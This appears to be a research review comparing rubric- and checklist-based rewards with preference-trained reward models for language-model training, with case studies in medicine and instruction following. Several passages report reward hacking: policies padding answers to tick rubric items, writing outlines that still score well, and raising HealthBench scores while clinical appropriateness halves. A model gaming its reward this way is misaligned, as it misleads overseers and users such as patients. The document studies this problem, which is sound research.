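# Rubric-based rewards as a test of how much human preference can be put into words

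## Rubric rewards, preference-trained rewards and what comparing them can show

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a scoring system gives each answer a number, called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model, called the *policy* during this stage, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

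For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running the code that the policy wrote or comparing its answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a letter of condolence, can't be checked this way. For these tasks, developers have two main options. They can show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model to predict such choices. Or someone can write a list of what a good answer should do, known as a rubric or checklist, and a language model can judge whether an answer meets each item.

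People can choose the answer they prefer without explaining why, but a rubric contains only what somebody managed to put into words. Comparing a rubric with a model fitted to recorded choices is therefore a rough test of how much of human preference can be put into words. If a good rubric ranks answers as well as the model does, little was lost by writing the preferences down. If it ranks them worse, the shortfall might come from preferences that people have but cannot state, or from something more mundane, such as an item someone forgot to include.

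### One training loop, two rewards

Both rewards feed the same machinery. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a policy on rubrics with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's account of how it trained a family of reasoning models, used the same method with a reward learned from choices. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in Gunjal's experiments and 8 in Nvidia's. The reward function scores each one, and the procedure then standardizes the scores within the group:

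advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. Nvidia's preference stage ran for around 800 such steps. Because of the subtraction, only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the policy learns nothing when every answer in the group gets the same score. The policy also drifts toward whatever scores well, even when the scoring is mistaken.

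The raw material of the learned reward is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person (or a model standing in for a person) preferred. A *preference-trained reward model* gives each response a single score, r, and an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, where it stands beside a rubric-based alternative, write it in this form:

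P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the model, engineers put a layer that outputs one number on top of a language model, then adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores have no unit and no fixed zero, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability. They also can't represent disagreement between people. If half the raters love a joke and half hate it, the model gives it a score in between.

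Not all of the preference pairs record human choices. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 come from two public collections that people annotated. The others include pairs that the team constructed by having a language model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and labeling that answer as the worse one, without anyone comparing the two responses.

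A rubric reward starts from the other end. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and asks four things of a rubric: that its criteria stand in plain language, that they have an explicit structure, that each can stand alone, and that different assessors can check them and get the same result. In reinforcement learning the list usually belongs to one prompt. A *judge*, which is a language model in a grader's role, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and Gunjal and colleagues turn the verdicts into a reward:

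reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. The weights come from labels, with 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion, 0.7 for an "Important" one and 0.3 for an "Optional" one. Scoring with this formula is called *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, also tested in the same experiments, the judge sees the whole list and gives one overall score. If the list has a single item that a program can check, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics and coding.

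Rubrics are attractive partly because they are easier to update. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe points out that preference data combine every consideration into one choice, so a developer who changes a policy on, say, medical questions has to collect new comparisons. With a rubric, the developer edits a line. Safety training adopted this approach early. Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, which Wolfe counts as forerunners, derive the training signal from written principles.

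Developers still use both rubric rewards and preference-trained rewards. Spangher, Huang and colleagues write in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) that developers now improve models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and automatic verifiers. But Wang and colleagues reported in December 2025 that they still train a Bradley-Terry model on preference pairs and add rule-based checks at later stages. The two kinds of reward can also be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when those rubrics rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

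### Two answers, two rankings

In an invented example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. There are two responses to score, and the rubric has three criteria.

| | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a method that is safe for wool | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Says to test a hidden patch first | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Is concise | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Rubric reward | | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |
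| Preference-trained score | | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Response B scores higher on the rubric, but most people who see both responses prefer A. The preference-trained model also scores A higher, by 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a person will choose A.

The two rows of scores have different units, so comparing 0.85 with 1.2 is meaningless. The order within each row can be compared, and here the two rows put the answers in opposite orders. If these two answers were the whole GRPO group, standardization would turn the preference scores into +1 for A and −1 for B, and the rubric scores into −1 for A and +1 for B. The two rewards would then push the policy in opposite directions with equal force, even though the rubric scores differ by only 0.2.

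We can conclude that the rubric missed something about A that words cannot capture only after ruling out five other explanations.

**The rubric lacks the criterion.** Perhaps A starts by telling the reader to blot the stain before it sets, B says this only in its fourth paragraph, and nothing in the rubric mentions urgency. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. It also finds that model-written rubrics suffer less from a failure to generate good criteria than from a failure to select them from a larger pool, so the missing criterion may have been written and then left out. Wang and colleagues found a simpler case with an automatic instruction checker. When asked for a summary within 300 words, a policy could get full reward for a bad one as long as it stayed under the limit. Anyone can say roughly what is wrong with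 a bad summary, so a gap like this shows that the rubric is incomplete and is no evidence of a limit on what language can express.

**The rubric includes the criterion but words it badly.** Suppose A's method uses only cold water. A has no need to warn the reader to test a hidden patch first, but it loses 0.7 for leaving the warning out. Whoever wrote the item meant something like "does not put the jumper at risk", which A satisfies. Researchers can measure how much wording matters when everything else is fixed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a search procedure that breaks instructions into the smallest fragments that change a model's behaviour, then reassembles the useful ones. Across six benchmarks, it matched existing prompt optimizers or beat them by up to 14% at equal budgets. Those optimizers were already good at finding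 wordings, and someone writing a rubric one line at a time presumably does worse than any of them.

**The judge gets it wrong.** In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several judges on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and a criterion, giving every judge the same criterion texts. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies, the judges matched the human label between 70% and 81% of the time. The wine example takes six verdicts. If a judge had an 80% chance of getting each one right and its errors were independent, it would get all six right about one time in four. Adding judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to err on the same items. When Rao and Callison-Burch pooled verdicts into a jury, the jury never reliably beat the best single judge.

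**The criteria are right but are combined wrongly.** A and B both satisfy the first criterion, so the difference between them is (0.3 − 0.7) / 2.0, and the ranking depends on whether a patch test matters more than brevity. If those two weights were swapped, A would win, 0.85 to 0.65. The weights in such formulas are round numbers that a researcher assigned to labels, and Gunjal and colleagues themselves call fixed weighted sums brittle and hard to tune. Some judgements can't be expressed by any choice of weights. For example, people may value brevity only once the advice is sound, but a sum adds 0.3 for a short answer even if it ruins the jumper. Fitting the weights to real choices, or fitting a model that allows criteria to interact, will show whether this was the problem.

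**Recorded choices are an imperfect measure of quality.** At a probability of 0.69, B wins about three comparisons in ten even if the model is exactly right, so one choice is weak evidence. Averaging over many comparisons reduces that noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a *spurious feature*, one that predicts choices without being part of the quality at issue. Spangher and colleagues, who work with votes and verdicts from real communities, give the example of the time of day at which someone posted a text. A preference-trained model can learn such a feature, while a sensible rubric will leave it out and so predict the choices less well. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in their smaller reward models, which were influenced more by the style of a response than by its overall quality. Their larger models were less prone to this. Which features count as spurious is partly a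 matter of opinion, though. If A wins because it has tidy bold headings, researchers may disagree about whether to remove the headings as an artifact or accept that people like them.

Whatever remains after all five checks is evidence of preference that people share and cannot state. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people use in acting and judging but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1966) began *The tacit dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The evidence always comes from ruling out other explanations, so it is only as good as the list of explanations considered. Spangher and colleagues formally split preference into checkable, statable and remaining parts, with a separate term for noise and personal taste. They tried more criteria, better wording, stronger judges and more flexible ways of combining the criteria,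 but they still decline to call what is left tacit knowledge and speak only of "gaps".

### When the rubric wins

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that rubrics captured everything that mattered because a policy trained on them beat one trained on another signal. What the win shows depends on how the researchers scored the two policies.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote detailed criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for generating and refining rubrics, uses HealthBench for both training and testing. Of 1,704 prompts, it uses 1,204 to train a model with machine-written rubrics and the other 500 to test that model against the physicians' rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the judge in both stages. This is a reasonable way to compare rubric generators,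 but it is circular as a test of whether rubrics capture preference. The test omits anything the physicians didn't write down, and if the policy learned in training to exploit a quirk of the judge, doing so will raise its test score too. Gunjal and colleagues also used a multiple-choice science exam, which avoids this circularity but measures whether answers are correct, not whether people like them.

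The *Nemotron-Cascade* results show how much the choice of test matters. After the preference stage, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where a language model judges open-ended answers, but fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks by rule whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. The Nvidia team attributes the drop to overlap between its training prompts and the test's, and adds that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions. In early experiments, training on a rule-based instruction checker alone reduced the gains from the preference stage. If a comparison of stated criteria and learned preference used only one of these two benchmarks, the choice of benchmark would decide the result.

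A rubric can also match a preference-trained model because that model is weak. The model only imperfectly represents what can be recovered from people's choices. When Wang and colleagues fitted reward models of four sizes from the same family, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest. A rubric that only matches the smallest model therefore hasn't captured everything recoverable from the choices. The reward model with the top RewardBench score also didn't always produce the best policy, so the ranking of reward models is uncertain too.

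Counting how often a judge with a rubric picks the response that people picked is a better measure than the rubric-based test, and I think most readers would accept it as fair. But a correct verdict does not establish that the stated criterion produced it, because with two options a judge can be right by luck or for a reason nobody would endorse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that judges gave with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. Across mainstream models, 20 to 30% of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, one that was factually wrong or that focused on a minor problem and missed the main one. The exact share is uncertain because the check relies on another language model to match the critiques.

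### What the judge adds to the words

The third criterion in the wine example depends on the word *concise*. Gunjal and colleagues had nearly the same item in a generic rubric that they applied to every prompt. The item sets no word limit, and it doesn't specify that a reply about a stain should be shorter than one about a tax dispute. A program that can only count characters couldn't apply it, but a language model can, because training on human writing has given the model a working sense of what people call concise. The rubric doesn't contain that sense. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Polanyi's more general argument that explicit knowledge must be tacitly understood before anyone can apply it.

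A rubric's high score therefore reflects both its wording and the judge that applies it. In this literature, a preference is *articulable* if someone can state it in words that a given judge can apply, so whether it counts as articulable can depend on the judge. A gap that appears with a small judge may close with a larger one even if the rubric stays the same. For the same reason, a three-word criterion can score very well without showing that those three words fully describe the preference.

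Spangher and colleagues try to separate the two contributions. They distinguish *performance*, how well a model with a given prompt matches a set of labels, from *articulability*, how much of a concept one party can convey to another in words. To measure articulability, they have two models play a guessing game. One model gets a prompt, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?", and labels a batch of texts. The other sees only the texts and labels, and has to write a prompt that would have produced those labels. The first model then labels new texts using the reconstructed prompt, and the researchers measure how much information the two sets of labels share. They did this for about 1,200 concepts in eight domains and extrapolated the results to ever larger models.

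Concepts that depend on a local pattern, like the surprise ending, already pass between models. Concepts about a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent, seem likely to pass once models improve. Concepts related to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", level off below the threshold however far the curves are extended. Yet people agreed with each other at moderate to high levels on 76% of the concepts that gave models trouble. The paper concludes that the limits depend on the "executor", the model that carries out the prompt. That seems right, but agreement shows only that people share a concept, not that anyone can articulate it. People may agree on what counts as a comic voice without being able to explain it to each other or to a machine, as Polanyi described.

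Something similar may be happening in ordinary rubric grading. On all seven data sets where criteria had graded levels rather than yes-or-no answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The starkest case is a set of essays by learners of English, where the raters put 36.3% of their marks at the top two levels and none of the five judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% there. One explanation is that the raters followed conventions, not mentioned in the criterion texts, about how good a learner's essay must be for a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch call this exploratory because they worked it out from the errors afterwards. Another reason for caution is that a further judge, Perplexity's Decider, came within half a point of the raters' own consistency using the same texts. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the texts to untrained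 human readers, but have not done so. If those readers also marked low, the texts would be leaving out something the raters used, whereas marks like the raters' would show that the texts are enough for people and that the judges are at fault.

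## Rubrics as Rewards: training on written criteria in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained one language model on several rewards and compared the results. They chose medicine and science, where questions often have recognizably good answers but a program can seldom check them by matching text. The team also varied who wrote the criteria, what the writer had seen and how the judge combined the verdicts, so the experiment offers some evidence about which parts of a preference are hard to write down.

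### How a model wrote the rubrics

The team collected about 20,000 questions for each field from public data sets, each with a reference answer from a human expert or a stronger language model. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote a rubric from each question and its reference answer. Their instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. In addition to Essential, Important and Optional, they used a fourth label, Pitfall, for common mistakes. Avoiding one earned a weight of 0.8.

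One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two Essential criteria, applying the formula and recommending about 150. Three Important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's own values. An Optional criterion covers the meaning of the base deficit (a measure of the acidity), and the pitfall is failing to mention the danger of overcorrection.

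The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and training ran for 300 steps of GRPO.

### What the criteria added

For medicine, the team tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria. That is nearly ten per conversation. The score is calculated like the rubric reward, except that some criteria carry negative points and the sum is divided by the total of the positive points only.

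In the most informative comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained on other HealthBench conversations and changed only the training signal.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (fine-tuning) | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
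| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the plain 1-to-10 score did little, leaving the model about level with Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 23.6% in the first version of the paper. When the judge was given a good rubric, the trained model scored 12 points higher. The one-point lead of model-written rubrics over human-written ones is too small to mean much, since similar scores in the first version had error margins of up to a point.

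The relative gain over the plain score in this comparison is 50%, which is higher than the headline figure. In the published version, from the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues claim gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The science result is weak evidence because the first version put that gain at 13%, and some of the GPQA scores in that version had a standard deviation of five percentage points across four runs.

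Rubrics helped only when they were specific to the question. In the first version of the paper, a model trained with a generic rubric, which required only that an answer be correct, complete, concise and useful, scored 24.7% on HealthBench, against 24.9% for one trained with the plain score. Nearly every good answer meets these criteria, and GPT-4o-mini presumably looks for them anyway, so writing them down added no new information.

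Criteria don't have to be written separately for each prompt, however. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selected the relevant criteria for each prompt from a shared set. Training on these worked better than training on fixed lists or on rubrics a model wrote for each prompt, and nearly as well as training on HealthBench's own criteria. Apparently, general criteria can capture much of what physicians want from an answer, as long as something selects the ones that apply.

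Training on the full rubrics also scored higher than training on only the Essential items, 37.2% against 34.9%. Removing only the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes matter. Their published samples suggest a simpler explanation, which is inconsistent wording. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake, while the one in a chemistry rubric describes avoiding it. If the judge saw the items in that form, it couldn't correctly treat "met" as good in both cases.

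### Weighing the criteria

In the first version of the paper, implicit aggregation, where the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole list, scored higher on HealthBench than explicit aggregation, which combines the verdicts using fixed weights. The scores were 31.1% and 25.6% with o3-mini's rubrics, and 31.9% and 29.8% with GPT-4o's. The importance labels didn't seem to help the judge either, as the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8% when they were removed from the rubric.

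The bicarbonate rubric shows how a fixed sum can score a worse answer higher. Suppose one answer meets every criterion except the dose, telling the doctor to start with 400. It earns 4.2 of the 5.2 possible points, or 0.81. A second answer applies the formula, recommends 150, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but omits the intermediate steps, the patient's values and the remark about the base deficit. It earns 3.5, or 0.67. Any doctor would prefer the second answer, as would a judge who could consider the whole list and see that the first gets the dose wrong.

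So criteria may be easier to state than their relative weights. Someone can list what matters in an answer about acidosis without being able to put a number on how much the arithmetic should count when the dose is wrong. But the experiment allows other explanations. The weights were defaults that had not been tuned. Explicit aggregation also needs seven or eight verdicts from a small judge, and each can be wrong. And a judge asked for an overall score can use standards outside the rubric, in which case part of the gain comes from unwritten judgement.

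A later experiment separates some of these possibilities. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and kept the text of the criteria the same throughout. It reports the ordinary HealthBench score and a second score, called appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training. One criterion, for example, is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

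| Reward | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, weights changed | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights made no difference, but dropping the criterion-by-criterion sum recovered 9 to 11 points of appropriateness. The proposed explanation is that a sum lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by collecting easy points, as in the wrong-dose case.

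The fourth row is the most relevant to how much can be put into words. In that condition, the judge gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them. This written rule did nearly as well as the judge's overall score. At least in medicine, much of what the fixed weights missed could be stated as a rule that some criteria count only when they are all met, which no list of weights can express.

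The results were less encouraging in science, where neither the overall score nor the grouping recovered more than 3.2 points. Rewriting each group as a single new criterion recovered 7.5. All of these figures depend on a language model's judgments of appropriateness, and every trained model in the table did worse on appropriateness than the untrained one.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two kinds of aggregation on a much stronger model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, which the South Korean company NAVER trained for medicine. The results were mixed. After 200 training steps, the weighted sum led the overall score by 56.2 to 50.5 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Adjusting for length reversed the order, with 3.8 for the weighted sum and 31.9 for the overall score. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers about twice as long as the other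 model's, and they met 89.6% of the positive criteria in the training rubrics, compared with 72.9%.

NAVER's team suggests that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once further detail no longer improves the answer, while a sum rises with every additional item. If so, the judge was using a sense of when an answer has said enough, which the rubric didn't contain. It might still be possible to write this sense down, since a criterion could penalize padding. But on this model, the 2025 finding in favor of implicit aggregation holds only if the test accounts for length.

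### What the reference answers contributed

Training with rubrics from a model that had seen a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, nearly four points higher than with rubrics from a model that had not. Using a more capable model to write the rubrics didn't make up the difference. Without references, rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smallest used to write them, led to a score of 31.9%, and rubrics by GPT-4o led to 34.2%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that purely synthetic rubrics miss some of the subtler criteria needed for training.

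The example therefore held information that the writer couldn't, or at least didn't, work out from the question. In the bicarbonate case, a capable model reading the question alone might well have written that only part of the calculated dose is safe at first, but the figure "about 150" came from the reference. Once that figure is in the rubric, it is fully explicit. Experts may often follow a criterion when they write an answer, even though they might not think of it when asked for a list, and someone else can then identify it from the answer. A rubric written from the prompt alone would leave such a criterion out, and the gap would look like tacit knowledge even though the experts' knowledge could have been put into words if someone had asked for it in the right way.

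The form of the information mattered too. A model trained with a judge that compared each response directly with a reference answer scored 31.7%, and turning the reference answers into criteria added four points. Training a model to imitate expert answers word by word gave the worst result in the table. An example seems to be most useful after someone has said what is good about it.

Part of the four-point gain may come from learning what scores well on HealthBench rather than from better medical judgement. In this comparison, both the training conversations and the test came from HealthBench. HealthBench supplies clinician-approved answers for 4,203 of its conversations, and if these served as the references, the rubric writer may have learned from them what the benchmark tends to reward. A test with references from one group of doctors and criteria from another would separate these two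 sources of the gain.

Criteria also helped make up for a weak judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, rubrics raised the final score from 22.0% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The pattern isn't entirely regular, because a 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, but it fits the idea that a written criterion supplies information the judge lacks. A stronger judge may already rate a partial dose as safer without the criterion, and would then gain less from it.

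### Grading a rubric-trained model by rubric

HealthBench also grades answers against written criteria, so it is a partly circular test for a policy trained on rubric rewards. Even when different people write the training and test criteria, the policy can learn to write answers that do well under any checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of several later studies of how models exploit such rewards, classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as requiring the answer to include something. A model that includes more in its answers will therefore tend to score higher, whether or not anyone wanted the extra material.

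Someone who saw only the HealthBench score of the Qwen3-4B model trained on the weighted sum would conclude that training had worked, although the model's appropriateness had fallen by more than half.

NAVER's finished model has a milder version of the same problem. KMed-31B scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of the 42.3 that NAVER measured for Claude Opus 5, a far more capable general model from Anthropic. But on questions about published clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, it was 11 points behind Claude and no better than the Gemma model it started from. The component that handles consultations had gained 23.1 points on HealthBench Hard, and the largest share, 12.5 points, came from training on rubrics fixed in advance. In the version of KMed-31B that answers without a reasoning stage, the score for awareness of the patient's context rose from 9 to 36, and completeness more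 than doubled. Accuracy rose from 35 to 44, and communication quality slipped from 73 to 70.

These are real improvements if patients need a model that asks about missing facts and covers the relevant points. NAVER designed its training data to teach those behaviors, which exams can't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 71.3% on a difficult medical exam, the best result in NAVER's comparison, but only 23.1 on HealthBench Hard. However, neither an exam nor a checklist records which answer a patient or doctor would prefer.

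Gunjal and colleagues ran a test that they describe in terms of human preference. They took 3,027 approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse copy of each, for instance by removing a dosage or a safety warning. People screened the copies to confirm they were worse. Judge models of several sizes then scored both versions. They scored the approved answer higher more often when they had a rubric, and the rubric helped the small judges most.

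This shows that criteria help a judge notice damage. Preferences are usually harder to predict, because both answers may be sound and differ in emphasis, tone or length. The rubric may also have leaked the answer. If the rubric writer's reference was the same approved answer that the judge later scored, the rubric in effect described the winner. Rubrics written without references avoid this problem, and in the first version of the paper they still beat plain scoring, though by a smaller margin.

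Research planning provides stronger evidence that people notice the benefits of rubric training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had machine learning experts compare them with the original model's plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of judgements (±5.3 points), and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale. They also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. The written criteria therefore captured enough of what these experts valued to improve the plans noticeably, though a comparison with the original model can't show how much the criteria left out.

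The medical and science experiments have a similar limitation because Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a policy on a reward model fitted to recorded choices. They argue that such models are expensive and tend to pick up superficial features like length and formatting, but their main baseline was a 1-to-10 score from GPT-4o-mini, a small judge not trained on preference pairs for the task. The 31% gain therefore measures how much written criteria add to that judge's unaided scoring. Measuring how much of the preference signal the criteria capture requires a comparison with a model trained on the choices themselves, which other researchers have made for instruction following.

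## Checklists against reward models in instruction following

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained several copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat version of the model used in the medical experiments. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. For one copy, a checklist determined which answers counted as better. Two others learned from Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), reward models that other groups had already fitted to preference data. ArmoRM combines scores for several fixed qualities. Another copy learned from a *rubric-free judge*, a language model that gives an overall score without a list of criteria.

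### From flawed answers to training pairs

A language model can write a checklist from the instruction alone, but the list tends to repeat the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues had four small Qwen models attempt each of 130,000 instructions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the attempts and listed the ways an answer could fail, phrasing each as a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to make a sentence with "dense", the questions were whether the text contains "dense" (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

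In a check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred checklists drawn from flawed answers 56% of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. The biggest difference was in how many items tested only one thing, 90% against 68%. Policies trained on the two kinds of checklist did equally well on the InFoBench benchmark, but on FollowBench those trained on checklists from flawed answers scored 75.3%, against 72.8% for the others. The flawed answers supplied criteria that the rubric writer had missed, as good reference answers did in the medical experiments.

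The 72-billion-parameter model also judges the policy's answers. It scores each item from 0 to 100, and the team averages 25 of these scores. Language models are bad at counting letters or words, so for items about surface form the model also writes a short program that scores the answer 0 or 100, and the team averages this with the judge's score. The total is a weighted average of the item scores. Using fewer than 25 scores made little difference on simple formatting constraints but noticeably weakened training on constraints about content and situation, where the judge has more to interpret.

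The team uses the total only to decide which of two answers is better. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the team keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. They then train the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reinforcement learning loop. The reward models label pairs in the same way, but the team keeps the pairs with the largest gap in overall score. When the team tried both filters on checklist scores, choosing one over the other made little difference.

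In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview could still score well on a checklist. For example, an outline of a cover letter can mention the applicant's experience, the job and a polite ending without being a letter anyone could send. The team therefore added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. Few people would think to write such an item in advance, but once the team had seen the failure, they needed only two sentences to write it.

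### What the criteria added

Three of the five benchmarks test explicit constraints. FollowBench adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to five, and its hard satisfaction rate counts an answer only if it meets all of them. IFEval applies its rule-based checks either strictly or after tidying the answer a little. InFoBench breaks each request into yes-or-no requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests, and a language model compares the policy's answer with one from a version of GPT-4.

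| | Unmodified policy | Skywork | ArmoRM | Rubric-free judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
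| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist's clearest advantage is on FollowBench, where the other three signals all left the policy slightly worse than before. Skywork lowered scores most on the simplest requests, those with one constraint, where the share of satisfactory answers fell from 87.4% to 79.6%. With five constraints, the share rose by two points. The checklist and Skywork differ most on content constraints, such as a requirement to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. On these, the checklist raised the policy's score from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8.

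The other constraint benchmarks are less decisive. By IFEval's strict count, the checklist policy only matches the unmodified model, and it leads the policies trained on other signals because those signals lowered the score. On InFoBench, ArmoRM came within a point of the checklist, even though the benchmark also grades by a list of requirements and so should suit the checklist best. The starting model matters too. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the raw Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, the checklist policy scored 51.7 on FollowBench, while a model trained to imitate WildChat answers scored 55.8.

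Learning from a larger model was not enough by itself to improve the policy. The checklists and scores come from a model ten times the policy's size. The rubric-free judge is the same large model and also scores each answer 25 times, but training on its scores made the policy worse on four of the five benchmarks and no better on the fifth by the plain count. Training the policy to imitate the large model's own answers cut its Arena-Hard score to 32.6.

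The full checklist reward also includes the programs, which the rubric-free judge lacked. Without the programs, the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the rubric-free judge's policy. That difference is the best estimate of what the written criteria added. The programs alone reached 73.6, so a good part of the improvement could be obtained from constraints explicit enough for a few lines of code to check.

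There are two reasons for caution about the 3.5 points. First, the published FollowBench table has identical scores for the rubric-free judge and another baseline at the three hardest levels, which looks like a copying error, though the average of 70.3 fits the judge's row and not the other one. Second, the judge may not have been entirely without criteria. The published scoring prompt has lines about following the request, staying on topic and matching the context, and the rubric-free judge's prompt was nearly identical. If it kept those lines, the comparison measures only the value of criteria written for each request.

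One example shows how specific criteria can help a judge. The request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a rubric, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. Anyone could have written these criteria, and the model was able to apply them, but it did so only when given the checklist.

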